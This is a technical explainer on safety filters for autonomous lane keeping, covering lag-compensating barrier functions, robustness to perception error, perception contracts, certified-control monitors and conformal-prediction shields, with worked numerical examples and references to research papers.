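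### Steering that responds gradually

A queue of commands suits a delay after which each command takes full effect. A steering mechanism behaves differently, because the wheels start to move soon after the command and approach the new angle gradually. Chen and colleagues model this as a first-order lag. If u is the tangent of the commanded steering angle and e is the tangent of the actual one, then

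de/dt = (u − e) / ξ

where ξ is the lag. With ξ = 0.3 seconds, the wheels complete 63% of a change in 0.3 seconds and 95% in 0.9 seconds.

The ellipse filter fails when steering lags. Without lag, the barrier function h changes at the rate A + B u, so a new command u affects the rate at once. With lag, the rate is A + B e, which does not contain u, so if h is falling too fast, no command can slow it at that instant. This is why the car left the safe set in the simulation mentioned in the first section.

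Chen and colleagues keep the filter but apply it to a predicted state, which they obtain by extending the car's present motion over the length of the lag:

ŷ = y + ξ V ψ

ψ̂ = ψ + ξ (V / l) e

This prediction has a convenient property. Differentiating both lines and substituting the lag equation gives

dŷ/dt = V ψ̂

dψ̂/dt = (V / l) u

For small heading errors, these are the equations of a car without lag, where the command acts directly on the heading. The old filter therefore works on the predicted state with the same formula, and the same proof guarantees that the predicted state stays in the ellipse.

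The actual car has to stay in the ellipse too. This follows from the shape of h, which curves downwards in every direction, like a dome. Extending the car's motion in a straight line along a dome can only overestimate the height, so

h(predicted) ≤ h(actual) + ξ dh/dt

As long as h(predicted) is at least zero, rearranging gives

dh/dt ≥ −h(actual) / ξ

This is the barrier condition from the previous section, with α = 1/ξ. If the actual and predicted states both start in the ellipse, both stay there.

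Chen, Molnar and Orosz (2026), in *Lag-Compensating Control Barrier Functions for Feasible Safety-critical Control*, prove a general version for linear systems. They also show that if the original filter keeps its commands within a limit, the lag-compensating filter keeps them within the same limit. It compensates for the lag by using a smaller safe set instead of stronger commands. The result does not solve the ellipse's problem at high speed, where the original filter already requires more steering than the tyres can support.

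### The same car with and without the lag

Chen and colleagues simulate a car 1.8 m wide, with a wheelbase of 2.7 m, a front overhang of 0.9 m and a rear overhang of 0.7 m. It travels at 10 m/s in a 3.5 m lane, with a lag of 0.3 seconds. With the sign of b corrected, as explained in the previous section, the ellipse has b = −0.431, c = −0.149 and d = 0.0537.

Suppose this car is 0.4 m left of centre, points 0.05 radians (2.9°) to the left and has its wheels turned slightly left, with e = 0.02 (1.1°). The filter without lag compensation calculates

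h = 0.0537 − 0.0025 − 0.0086 − 0.0238 ≈ +0.019

so it classifies the car as safe. The predicted state is

ŷ = 0.4 + 0.3 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.55 m

ψ̂ = 0.05 + 0.3 × (10 / 2.7) × 0.02 = 0.072 radians

and its barrier value is

h = 0.0537 − 0.0052 − 0.0171 − 0.0450 ≈ −0.014

The predicted state is outside the ellipse, so the car has already left the region where the lag-aware filter's guarantee holds. The filter should have intervened earlier to keep the car inside that region.

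Here the lag-free filter, with α = 1 per second, requires steering at least 2.9° to the right, which would be enough if the wheels turned instantly. But they are still pointing left and take about a tenth of a second to reach straight ahead. If the network keeps commanding left steering and the filter keeps applying its minimum correction, the car leaves the ellipse after a little over a quarter of a second. Its front left corner still stays about 16 cm inside the line, because the ellipse is smaller than the set of positions that fit in the lane. This unplanned margin can hide the error at 10 m/s, but a longer lag or a higher speed would use it up.

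### Why the usual alternative breaks down

Control engineers had a standard method for cases in which the command does not affect dh/dt directly. A high-order barrier function puts the original condition into a new function,

h₂ = dh/dt + γ h

with γ a positive rate, and then limits how fast h₂ may fall. The command does appear in the rate of change of h₂, multiplied by B/ξ. To find the steering limit, the filter divides by this factor.

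B is zero when the car is at the lane centre and points straight ahead, because h peaks there and a small change in heading has no effect on it. If the wheels are turned as the car passes through this state, h₂ falls at a rate of 2V²e²/l² whatever the command. For the simulated car, with both rates set to 1 per second, this is too fast for any command to satisfy the condition when the steering angle exceeds about 2.5°. Just beside this state, B is tiny but not zero, so dividing by B gives an enormous steering angle, to the left or right depending on which side of it the car is on.

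The filter therefore becomes singular in what should be the safest place in the lane. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, the high-order filter became singular and the run had to stop. The lag-compensating filter avoids this problem because it passes the nominal command unchanged at the corresponding predicted state.

Another option is a backstepping barrier function, which subtracts a penalty from h when the actual steering differs from that of a safe reference controller. In tests, this kept the car in its lane, but the safe region was smaller and the steering more abrupt than with the lag-compensating filter. Engineers also have to design the reference controller and tune the penalty, whereas the filter's only new parameter is the lag.

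All these results come from simulations on a straight lane at 10 m/s, with a conventional controller supplying the nominal command. The simulated car follows the same simplified equations as the proof, and the filter uses the exact lag.

### When the delay is not what the model assumes

During a pure delay, the wheels do not respond at all, and a lag only approximates this. In the worked example, suppose a new command had no effect for 0.3 seconds and the wheels stayed at 1.1° to the left. The car would reach an offset of 0.58 m instead of the predicted 0.55 m, and h would be −0.020 instead of −0.014, so a filter designed for a lag would underestimate the danger.

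For a pure delay, the shield can run the vehicle model forward through the commands already sent and apply the barrier condition to the predicted state. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) develops such a filter for systems with limits on both the state and the command, and tests it on adaptive cruise control, which regulates speed rather than steering. The filter is the continuous counterpart of the queue in the delayed game, but it uses a single predicted state instead of the forward set. It needs extra margin if wind or model error can move the car away from that prediction.

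A filter may also compensate for only part of the total delay. *Shared Control of Teleoperated Vehicles with Delay Compensated Safety Filtering* (2025), a simulation study of remotely driven vehicles, compensates for latency in control commands but leaves sensing delay to future work. *Delay-Aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022) criticises earlier research for treating computation time, actuator response and command processing separately, because a real car has all three delays at once.

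The steering delay varies, so engineers also have to choose which value to design for. In the worked example, the predicted state falls outside the ellipse if the delay exceeds about 0.19 seconds. If engineers designed for the 0.15 seconds they measured on a test bench and the delay rose to 0.3 seconds on the road, the shield would wrongly treat this state as safe. Designing for the longest possible delay avoids that mistake, but it makes the shield intervene more often, even when the steering responds quickly.

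## How can a shield act safely when the car's position is misjudged?

When a shield and a control law share one perception network, a single wrong estimate can both cause an unsafe command and let that command pass the shield.

Suppose the ellipse filter supervises the test car from the earlier sections at 8 m/s, with α = 1 per second. The car is 0.5 m left of centre and parallel to the lane. The perception network places the lane centre 0.8 m too far left, so it estimates that the car is 0.3 m right of centre. The control law steers 3° left to correct this, and the filter, which receives the same estimate, passes the command. With the true position, the filter would have limited left steering to 1.6°. If the wheels stay at 3°, the front left corner crosses the line after about 0.45 seconds.

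Researchers have developed two kinds of remedy. Engineers can assume a limit on the estimation error and design the shield to choose a command that is safe for every position within that limit of the estimate. Alternatively, they can require the controller to back its estimate with evidence that a simple program can check.

### Steering for the worst case

In the barrier condition, A + B u + α h ≥ 0, the drift term A, the steering effect B and the remaining room h all depend on the car's state. If the filter has only an estimate of that state with a known error limit, the true state could be anywhere in a box around the estimate. The filter must then choose a steering value u that satisfies the condition everywhere in the box.

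Take the earlier example of a car at 8 m/s with an estimated offset of 0.4 m and an estimated heading error of 0.05 radians, both to the left. When the estimate was exact, the filter required at least 2.9° of right steering. Now suppose that the offset may be wrong by up to 0.1 m and the heading by up to 0.01 radians. The most demanding state in the box has an offset of 0.5 m and a heading error of 0.06 radians, which gives

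h = 0.0606 − 0.0036 − 0.0141 − 0.0419 = 0.0010

A = −0.0940 and B = −1.014

u_s = −(−0.0940 + 0.0010) / (−1.014) = −0.0917

The filter therefore has to steer at least 5.2° to the right, nearly twice as much as before. If the errors go the other way and the car is at 0.3 m and 0.04 radians, it needs no right steering, but the filter cannot detect this. The errors in this example are also close to the largest the ellipse can tolerate. With an offset error of 0.11 m instead of 0.1 m, h would be negative at the most demanding state, so the car might already be outside the safe set.

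Checking every state in a box can be slow when the state has many quantities. Measurement-robust control barrier functions, which Dean, Taylor and colleagues presented at a 2020 robotics conference, avoid this by evaluating the condition only at the estimate and adding a safety margin ρ:

A + B u + α h ≥ ρ, with ρ = a + b |u|

The number a covers the error in A + α h, and b covers the error in B. The second part of the margin grows with the steering angle because a mistake about the effect of steering matters more when the car steers hard. In the example, the smallest values that cover the box are a = 0.052 and b = 0.191, and the filter then requires 8.4° of right steering. This is more than the 5.2° needed for the box, because the margin combines the fastest drift with the weakest steering effect, and the car cannot experience both at once because they occur at opposite corners of the box.

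If the error limits are too large, no steering angle satisfies the condition. In the example, this happens at about 0.43 m and 0.043 radians, where b becomes as large as the steering effect. Steering harder then increases the margin as fast as it helps meet the condition.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) proposes a compromise called a drift-measurement-robust barrier function, which uses the worst value of A + α h over the box but the estimated value of B. The table compares the results for the example.

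| Filter | Least right steering required |
|---|---|
| Trusts the estimate | 2.9° |
| Safe at every state in the box | 5.2° |
| Drift-measurement-robust | 6.5° |
| Measurement-robust | 8.4° |

The compromise alone does not guarantee safety, because steering may have less effect than estimated. The filter can then check whether its command also allows for this error. This check is also conservative. In the example, 6.5° is safe at every state in the box, but the check would confirm only commands of 8.4° or more.

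### Bounding the error image by image

A fixed error limit has to cover the worst image the camera will record, which makes the filter too cautious on a clear day. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) instead computes a new limit for each image. Its filter, also called GUARDIAN, is designed for attacks that change each pixel by at most a known amount ε.

At each step, a verification tool calculates the range of estimates that the perception network could output for any image within ε of the one it received. The calculation can run while the vehicle is moving because it covers only images close to the current one. GUARDIAN then widens the range by the network's ordinary error, which engineers have to establish beforehand, to produce a box that contains the true state.

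GUARDIAN chooses commands using Hamilton–Jacobi values, which are negative for states outside the safe set. The filter passes the nominal command if the value at the next step would be nonnegative for every state in the box, even under the worst disturbance. Otherwise, it outputs the command that makes the lowest possible value at the next step as high as possible.

The main test used a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, with a network that estimated its sideways position and heading from 8×16-pixel images. The aircraft had to stay within 10 m of the runway's centre line. The attack steered it off the runway when the filter was absent, but the filter kept it on. Each step took about 32 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop processor.

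For a few metres of the run, the box extended beyond the runway edge, so no command could be safe for every state in it. GUARDIAN commanded a full right turn. The safety proof still holds as long as steering right helps, or at least does no harm, at every possible state near the edge. The true state was safe at the previous step, so some permitted command keeps it safe, and a full right turn is at least as good as that command. The researchers also simulated 100,000 trajectories consistent with the images, and all of them stayed on the runway.

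GUARDIAN also handled larger errors than the barrier methods in a simple one-dimensional test. When the researchers doubled the measurement error, the measurement-robust filter could no longer find a valid command. Two related filters, called robust barrier functions, guaranteed only that the system would stay within an enlarged version of the safe set, which for a car could extend over the lane line.

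These results do not transfer directly to a car. The runway was 20 m wide, nearly six times the width of a 3.5 m lane. The image had 128 pixels, while LaneNet, a widely used lane-detection network, takes colour images of 512×256 pixels. Verification takes longer for networks with more layers and neurons, and the bounds on a large network may be too loose to be useful. The guarantee also relies on the strong assumption that no pixel changes by more than a small ε. It does not cover an attacker who paints a patch on the road, because the patch changes some pixels by far more than that.

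### When the possible positions need opposite commands

Acting for the worst case works well when all the possible states require steering in the same direction, but otherwise there may be no safe command. Suppose the filter estimates that the car is at the lane centre and pointing straight ahead, with possible errors of 0.4 m in position and 0.05 radians in heading. The box then contains both the state from the worked example, where the car needs at least 2.9° of right steering, and its mirror image, where it needs at least 2.9° of left steering.

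This problem is much more common in obstacle avoidance, because a robot heading straight for an obstacle can pass it on either side. Rober and colleagues tested several filters on a simulated robot with an obstacle between it and its goal, with 1,000 runs at each of six error levels. GUARDIAN's assumption about a common safe direction does not hold there. GUARDIAN often failed to choose a side before time ran out, and it allowed some collisions. The drift-measurement-robust filter had no collisions at any error level.

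The researchers also trained a neural network to supply the safety margin. The network first learned to reproduce the drift-measurement-robust filter's margin. They then adjusted it on simulated runs, penalizing unsafe positions, large changes to the nominal command and large margins. The learned filter also avoided every collision and usually reached the goal sooner. On a simulated drone at the higher of two reported error levels, an ordinary barrier filter crashed in 17.7% of runs, while the learned filter never crashed. The learned filter took 0.57 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary filter.

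In a test on a four-legged robot, the robot's position estimate fell short of the distance travelled by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The ordinary filter avoided both obstacles in seven of ten trials, and the learned filter avoided both in all ten.

The learned margin has no formal guarantee, because nothing prevents the network from outputting too small a margin in an unfamiliar state. It is also less useful for lane keeping. When the car is close to one line and the position error is small, steering away from that line is the right action in every state the car could be in, so the exact worst-case calculation can still find a safe action.

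### Perception contracts

A limit such as "within 0.1 m" treats all errors alike, although an error that is harmless at the lane centre may be dangerous near the line. A perception contract instead states, for each true state x, the set M(x) of estimates that the perception system may output. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state in the safe set and in all the intended surroundings, the perception system's estimate is in M(x).
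- Correctness: from every state in the safe set, any estimate in M(x) leads the controller to a command that keeps the car in the safe set.

If both conditions hold, the car never leaves the safe set, even though its estimates are wrong.

The 25-state lane without wind provides a simple example of a contract. Suppose the control law steers right if its estimate of y + 2p is positive, steers left if it is negative and holds its heading if it is zero. With perfect estimates, this law always picks a safe command. At (1, 1), where the car is left of centre and drifting left, the only safe command is to steer right, so M contains only estimates for which y + 2p is positive. At (0, 1), holding is also safe, so M also contains estimates for which y + 2p is zero. At (0, 0), every command is safe, so M contains every possible estimate.

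In 2022, Hsieh, Li and colleagues constructed such sets for a real lane-detection network, LaneNet, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. They simulated a small electric vehicle that drove at 2.8 m/s in a 4 m lane and steered using LaneNet's estimates of its offset and heading. They divided offsets up to 1.2 m and headings up to 15° into as many as 160 cells and treated each cell in two steps.

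The researchers first fitted a straight-line formula that predicts LaneNet's typical estimate from the true state, so that the set of permitted estimates follows the network's systematic errors. An optimisation program then searched for the unsafe estimate closest to that prediction. The permitted estimates are those within a circle just small enough to exclude it. This took under ten seconds per cell on average. The researchers then replaced LaneNet with these sets and used CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, to verify the controller's code together with the vehicle model.

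This procedure proves correctness but not conformance. Hsieh and colleagues measured how often LaneNet's estimates stay within the permitted sets, using at least 300 simulated images per cell. With the finest division, more than 90% of the estimates conformed in several cells. With 300 images, the true proportion in a cell is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one, at 90% confidence. The images covered three types of road in two lighting conditions, so the figures don't measure conformance in rain or snow. Hsieh and colleagues also warn that the figures are not the probability that the car is safe, because real driving produces states and surroundings in different proportions from the test.

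Conformance was near zero around the lane centre because the safety rule in that version required the combined offset and heading error never to increase. When this error is almost zero, nearly any mistake increases it, although the car is in no danger. The researchers then tried a rule that only requires the error to stay below a fixed limit, which removed the problem at the centre. Conformance stayed low where the car was far from the centre and pointing further out. The proof is therefore weakest in the states where a shield would be needed most, because the car has the least room there for a wrong command.

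### Correcting the estimate instead of the command

A contract gives the permitted estimates for a known true state. When the car is moving, only the estimate is available, so the shield must compute which true states could have produced it. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, call this set of states the preimage of the contract.

A Bayesian neural network learns the preimage, the set of true states that could have produced a given estimate, from data. Its parameters are random quantities instead of fixed numbers, so it can output a different possible state each time it processes the same estimate. Running it many times produces a set of possible states. It was trained on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from three hours of driving in the CARLA simulator.

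A risk rule then selects the riskiest state from this set. Risk rises as the car gets closer to the lane line, to the car in front or to a heading at right angles to the lane. The method passes the selected state to the ordinary controller, which steers and brakes as if it were the car's true state. Because the method corrects the estimate rather than the steering command, it needs a modular design in which a separate controller receives that estimate.

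The task combined lane keeping with following another car. Miao and colleagues tested every combination of three road layouts, six weather conditions and three steering laws, 54 scenarios in all. Every scenario was safe with perfect position data, but only the nine in clear weather were safe when LaneNet and an object detector estimated the positions. In the other 45, which had various amounts of fog and rain, the car either left its lane or hit the car in front.

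The correction made 33 of these 45 scenarios (73%) safe. On average, the corrected car took only 2.8% longer to finish than a car with perfect position data, so it did not stay safe by driving very slowly or stopping. The results do not separate lane departures from collisions, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from better lane keeping.

The other 12 scenarios failed because the predicted set sometimes did not contain the true state, which broke the conformance condition. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At 20 estimates per second, that would mean almost two misses per second. Many misses do no harm, as the 33 successes show, but the proof holds only if there are none. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering law and none with another, although all three steering laws were used with the same perception networks in the same weather.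 The states into which a controller steers the car may therefore affect how well the learned set works.

The proof also assumes that a command which is safe in the riskiest state is safe in all the less risky ones. This is reasonable for following another car, because braking hard enough for a gap of 10 m is also enough for 15 m. It is less reasonable for steering. If the car could be either 0.8 m left of centre or 0.7 m right of it, the state on the left is riskier, but steering right to correct for it could take the car over the right-hand line if the car is actually on the right. GUARDIAN fails in front of an obstacle because of the same conflict, and choosing a single state does not remove it.

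All the methods described so far depend on an error limit or a set of possible states that somebody has to justify. Statistical techniques such as conformal prediction can derive either from data, but the result is correct only with a stated probability.

### Making the controller supply evidence

Jackson and colleagues propose an architecture called certified control, in which the controller must submit a certificate with every action. The certificate is a package of evidence that the action is safe, and a small program called the monitor checks it before the action reaches the wheels. This architecture does not assume a limit on the perception error.

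A certificate contains the proposed action, some sensor data and, where necessary, an interpretation of that data, such as the positions of the lane lines. The sensors sign their data cryptographically, so the controller can choose which data to include but cannot alter or invent any without the monitor detecting it.

The design relies on an answer being easier to check than to find, as in Sha's example of the verified and unverified sorting programs. Jackson and colleagues demonstrate this with snow. A laser scanner, or LiDAR, measures the distance to the nearest object in many directions, and in snow many of its points are reflections from snowflakes. Their controller removes these points with a complicated filter and submits the rest to the monitor as a certificate. The monitor only checks that the remaining points are all beyond the stopping distance, cover the whole lane and have no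 large gaps between them. If the controller wrongly removes the points from a fallen branch, this leaves a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate. The monitor has 32 lines of code, which the researchers verified by hand, while the controller has 2,162.

According to Jackson and colleagues, a monitor needs to be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive, but an ordinary one that interprets sensor data itself cannot be all three. A verifiable monitor is simple enough to prove correct, a tolerant one intervenes only when the proposed action is dangerous, and a sensitive one prevents accidents across a wide range of normal conditions. A simple monitor that brakes whenever 10% of the laser points are close would stop for snow, while one with a 90% threshold would miss a motorcycle. Telling snow from a motorcycle requires sophisticated perception, which is too complex to verify.

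This argument rests on examples and is not a proof. Vörös and colleagues' filter arguably had all three properties on the test track, within its speed range, because it got the car's position from a precise satellite system and the lane was virtual. On a public road, it would also need an accurate map of every lane and reliable satellite reception. The argument is convincing for monitors that must find the lane with a camera.

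### Certificates for lane lines

An appendix to the paper applies the idea to lane following. The certificate contains a signed camera image, the proposed left and right lane lines as curves seen from above, and the settings needed to compare them with the image. The monitor makes two checks:

1. The geometric check tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet (3.66 m) on American motorways.
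2. The conformance check tests whether the image contains matching markings. The monitor picks out edges and bright areas, projects the proposed lines into the image and measures how well the two agree. The agreement has to be strong, and strongest on the proposed line itself.

The researchers ran the monitor on recorded drives with openpilot, including one on a rainy night. It caught several errors in openpilot's lane detection, and openpilot corrected each one within a few seconds. On a 1/10-scale car, they used extra strips of tape to make a simple lane detector report false lines, and the monitor rejected the false lines every time. For the recorded drives, they report that the monitor was right "in most cases" but do not say how often it rejected good lines, so its tolerance is hard to judge.

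Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, too slow for a controller that outputs 20 commands per second. The monitor has 325 lines of code, about a third of the length of even the simple lane detector. The researchers have not yet formally verified the monitor.

In the tests, the monitor also rejected some correct lines. This happened when other cars hid the markings, for example in a queue at traffic lights, and when a line was so faded that the agreement fell below the threshold. Jackson and colleagues reply that certified control only exposes this problem, since a faded line is weak evidence for anyone. But lane detectors make many of their errors on faded markings, so the car would often lack a certificate on the roads where it most needs help.

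False lines that pass both checks are more dangerous. Sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line. The researchers cite a video in which a Tesla nearly drove into a barrier, presumably because of such a reflection. The geometric check would have rejected the lines in that video, but a reflection in a less obvious position might pass.

The remedy is to add laser points on the proposed lines to the certificate, so that the monitor can check that the lines are on the ground. Richmond's MIT thesis, *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), develops this combined certificate. In the test, one strip of tape was on the floor and the other on a raised platform, positioned to look like a normal lane to the camera. The monitor correctly rejected the strips as lane lines.

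The combined check relies on an estimate of where the ground is. In the version that Jackson and colleagues tested, the controller calculates the ground plane and the monitor cannot verify it, so an error could still lead the monitor to accept a false line. The calculation is also unreliable on steep or uneven roads. Richmond's design includes a separate certificate for the ground plane.

A valid lane certificate shows that the proposed lines match the markings, with some blur to allow for small errors, but not that the steering command is safe. The monitor lets the car continue once the certificate is valid. A complete shield would also have to calculate the car's offset and heading from the certified lines and check the command against them, for example with the ellipse filter. It would need a figure, in centimetres, for the error that the blur allows. With an end-to-end network, a separate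 lane detector would have to supply the certificate.

### Braking as the fallback

When a certificate fails, the monitor in these experiments sends a stop command. The monitor in another MIT thesis, Chow's *Certified Control in autonomous vehicles with visual lane finding and LiDAR* (2021), likewise signals the car to brake. Chow gives examples from real driving data, a model car and simulation in which such monitors detected and mitigated unsafe situations.

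Stopping is less suitable for a lane-keeping fault than for an obstacle ahead, because braking does not steer the car. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 7.9 m/s² needs about 25 m to stop. If it brakes with its wheels straight on a bend of 300 m radius, it drifts about 1.1 m towards the outside of the bend, enough to take a car from the centre of a 3.5 m lane over the line. To stay in the lane it has to keep steering, but the monitor has just rejected the lane lines it would steer by. The car could follow the last lines that passed the check, since they usually extend further than its stopping distance. A patent application for certified control, reproduced on USPTO.report, allows for this kind of response, since its replacement action can include steering as well as braking.

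Needless braking can also cause an accident, because a following driver may not react in time. Jackson and colleagues call emergency braking on a clear motorway unacceptable. They do not consider handing control to the driver a good alternative, because people who supervise automation become less attentive. Certified control can also stop a car that could safely drive on, because a fault in the controller can prevent it from producing a valid certificate. The researchers consider it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but admit this is harder to defend when stopping is itself risky.

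Even a very low rate of wrong rejections can make a car brake often. If a monitor checks 20 certificates per second and wrongly rejects one in 10,000, the car brakes for no reason about every eight minutes. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining evidence from successive images, so that a line hidden for a moment would not trigger a stop. But a lane-keeping shield has little time to gather that evidence. Their experimental monitor waits 0.8 seconds for a missing certificate before it stops the car, while a steering error of 1° at 20 m/s takes a car over the line in 0.67 seconds.

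## What can be guaranteed when perception error is known only from data?

The worst-case methods in the previous section need a limit on the perception error, but nobody can derive one from first principles for a camera and a large network. Engineers can instead collect images from known positions, count the network's mistakes and build the shield from those counts. The guarantees then hold only with a stated probability, and only while the network makes mistakes at the same rates as in the data.

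### Counting a network's mistakes

The usual test case is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. The runway tests in earlier sections used versions of the same task. TaxiNet works like a modular lane-keeping controller that steers by offset and heading error. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested a version with the camera on the aircraft's right wing.

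But the aircraft, a Cessna 208B in *SAVER* (2024), taxis much more slowly than most cars drive, and it follows a single line with no traffic alongside. It also has far more room. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version with a limit of 8 m on either side, while the test car from earlier sections has 0.85 m.

Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the offsets into five ranges and the headings, up to 35° either way, into three. They then counted the network's predictions on 11,108 images. The network predicted the correct offset range for 62% of the images and the correct heading range for 70%. Its heading predictions were correct in 96% of the images where the aircraft pointed left, but in only 52% (1,017 of 1,972) of those where it pointed right. In the rest of the images where the aircraft pointed right, the network predicted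 "straight" 744 times and "left" 211 times.

### From counts to a set of possible states

Conformal prediction uses such data to replace a single estimate with a set that contains the true state with a chosen probability, 1 − α. The recipe, which *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) summarises, has four steps:

1. Collect n calibration images with known true states, which the network did not use in training.
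2. Give each image a score that is high when the network's output fits the true state badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the network assigns to the true state.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. While driving, put every state whose score is at or below the threshold into the set.

With 999 calibration images and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th lowest score. If that score is 0.9, the set contains every state to which the network assigns a probability of at least 10%. On a clear image, the network might assign 97% to one state, so the set contains only that state. On a blurred image, it might assign 55% to one state and 40% to another, so the set contains both.

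The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the set contains the true state. The argument assumes nothing about how the network works, but it requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) informally explains this as a distribution that stays the same across environments and over time.

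The 95% is an average over all images, as *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out. If 95% of the images are clear and 5% are foggy, and the set contains the true state in 98% of the clear images but only 38% of the foggy ones, the average is still 95%. According to *Super-Level-Set Regression* (2026), no method can guarantee exact coverage for each kind of case without strong assumptions about the data or uselessly large sets.

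Perception error can vary across regions, and engineers can partly account for this by computing a separate error bound for each one. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this for a small racing car that steers by its estimated heading and distance errors. Most of the large perception errors occurred near the corner of the track, so a single bound for the whole track would have been too loose on the straights.

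The size of the calibration set matters too. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the coverage of a set of thresholds varies with the calibration images used to compute it. With 825 images and a target of 99.5%, the threshold is the fourth-highest score, so it depends on a few unusual images. The true miss rate could easily be anywhere between 0.2% and 0.9%.

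### A shield for a set of states

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines conformal prediction with an ordinary shield computed as if perception were perfect. For each state and command, a program calculates the probability that the vehicle reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps if it issues that command and then steers as safely as possible. The ordinary shield allows the command if this probability is at most λ. The conformal shield allows a command only if the ordinary shield allows it in every state in the predicted set.

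The 25-state lane from the section on safety games illustrates the rule. Suppose the predicted set is {(1, 1), (0, 1)}, so the car is drifting left and is either one cell left of centre or at the centre. The only safe command in (1, 1) is −1, steering right, while both −1 and 0 are safe in (0, 1), so the shield allows only −1.

Now suppose the set is {(1, 1), (−1, −1)}. The car is either left of centre and drifting left, or right of centre and drifting right. The first state requires the command −1 and the second requires +1, so the shield allows no command. Scarbro and colleagues call this a stuck state.

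### What a car should do when no command is left

Scarbro and colleagues' method does not cover how to respond to a stuck state, but they list some options: take another reading, go straight, stop or alert a human operator. Going straight is a poor choice in the lane example. Holding the heading takes the car from (1, 1) to (2, 1) and from (−1, −1) to (−2, −1), and both resulting states are lost. Steering either way would save the car in one of the two cases.

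Waiting for one more reading lets the car drift only slightly at first. At 20 images per second, the next image arrives after 0.05 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s with a steering error of 1° moves only about 3 mm sideways, although it also turns by 0.4°. Ten readings would take half a second, which is most of the 0.67 seconds it takes that error to carry the car over the line.

Păsăreanu and colleagues model a system that takes another camera reading whenever a check on the network fails, and aborts after a set number of consecutive failures. The check passed 82% of their images. Ten failures in a row would happen about three times in 100 million if the readings were independent, but successive images from a moving car are not independent, because a shadow or a patch of worn paint stays in view across many images.

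A car can therefore wait for a few more images, but after that it needs a steering command from another source. As after a failed lane certificate, it could slow down while following the last reliable lane lines, or switch to a satellite receiver for its position. Slowing down also makes stuck states less likely, because a slower car drifts less per step and more commands are safe in each state. It would be better still to start slowing when only one safe command is left, before the car is stuck.

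### A small risk at every step

For perfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the risk over a whole drive. If the vehicle issues only commands that the ordinary shield allows, the probability that it reaches an unsafe state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

The proof assumes that the vehicle starts in a state where the shield allows at least one command, and that it never reaches a stuck state. Stuck states can occur even with perfect perception, because the risk of every command may exceed λ. The researchers give an artificial example in which a shielded controller is almost certain to reach one. Earlier probabilistic shields avoided the problem by comparing each command with the safest one available, so they always allowed at least one. But the safest command in a bad state may still be very dangerous, so those shields had no such limit on the total risk.

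Small risks add up quickly under this formula. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is 63% for λ = 0.001 and 1% for λ = 0.00001. At 20 commands per second, 1,000 steps take 50 seconds, and an hour has 72,000 steps. Keeping the bound at 1% for an hour requires a λ of about 0.00000014. To use such a value, engineers would have to know the probability of rare gusts and slippery patches with similar precision.

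The bound cannot be improved in general, because some systems fail with probability exactly λ at every step. It is probably pessimistic for a particular lane, because the shield limits the risk over several future steps to λ and the formula counts that risk again at each step. Looking further ahead does not lower the bound, although it may make a particular system safer.

### Why the guarantee is only local

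With imperfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues aim for a much weaker guarantee, called local safety, which covers one command at a time. Local safety means that, with probability at least 1 − α, the vehicle could still avoid unsafe states after the command with probability at least 1 − λ, provided that perception is perfect from then on. They leave a guarantee for the whole drive to future work.

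If the set misses the true state with probability at most α at each step, the probability of at least one miss over n steps is at most nα. Keeping this bound at 1% over 1,000 steps requires α = 0.00001, and conformal prediction then needs at least 99,999 calibration images. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, and the only valid set is the one that contains every state.

Even the local statement holds only if the calibration images come from the same distribution as the images the shielded vehicle records. Steering breaks this condition because each command changes the images the vehicle records next.

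Suppose a conformal set misses the true state in 2% of images near the lane centre and 30% of images near the edge. If 10% of the calibration images come from near the edge, the overall miss rate is 4.8%, within a target of 5%. With the same camera, road and weather, a network that spends 40% of its time near the edge would have a miss rate of 13.2%. A shield also changes the distribution of images, because it changes where the car goes.

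Scarbro and colleagues suggest driving with the shield, collecting new calibration images, recomputing the threshold and repeating, but they have not tested whether this works. Other researchers correct for the change directly. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) enlarges the prediction set by the largest amount a policy change could add to the score. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) does something similar for controllers based on barrier functions. Both methods have to assume a limit on how much a policy change can affect the scores.

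*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights the calibration data instead. In the lane example, each image from near the edge would get a weight of four and each image from near the centre a weight of two-thirds. This works for a change in how often situations occur, like the one steering causes, but not for a change in what happens in a given situation. Fog is a change of that kind, because the same position on the road now produces a different image. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) makes this distinction precise.

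### Counting errors separately for each state

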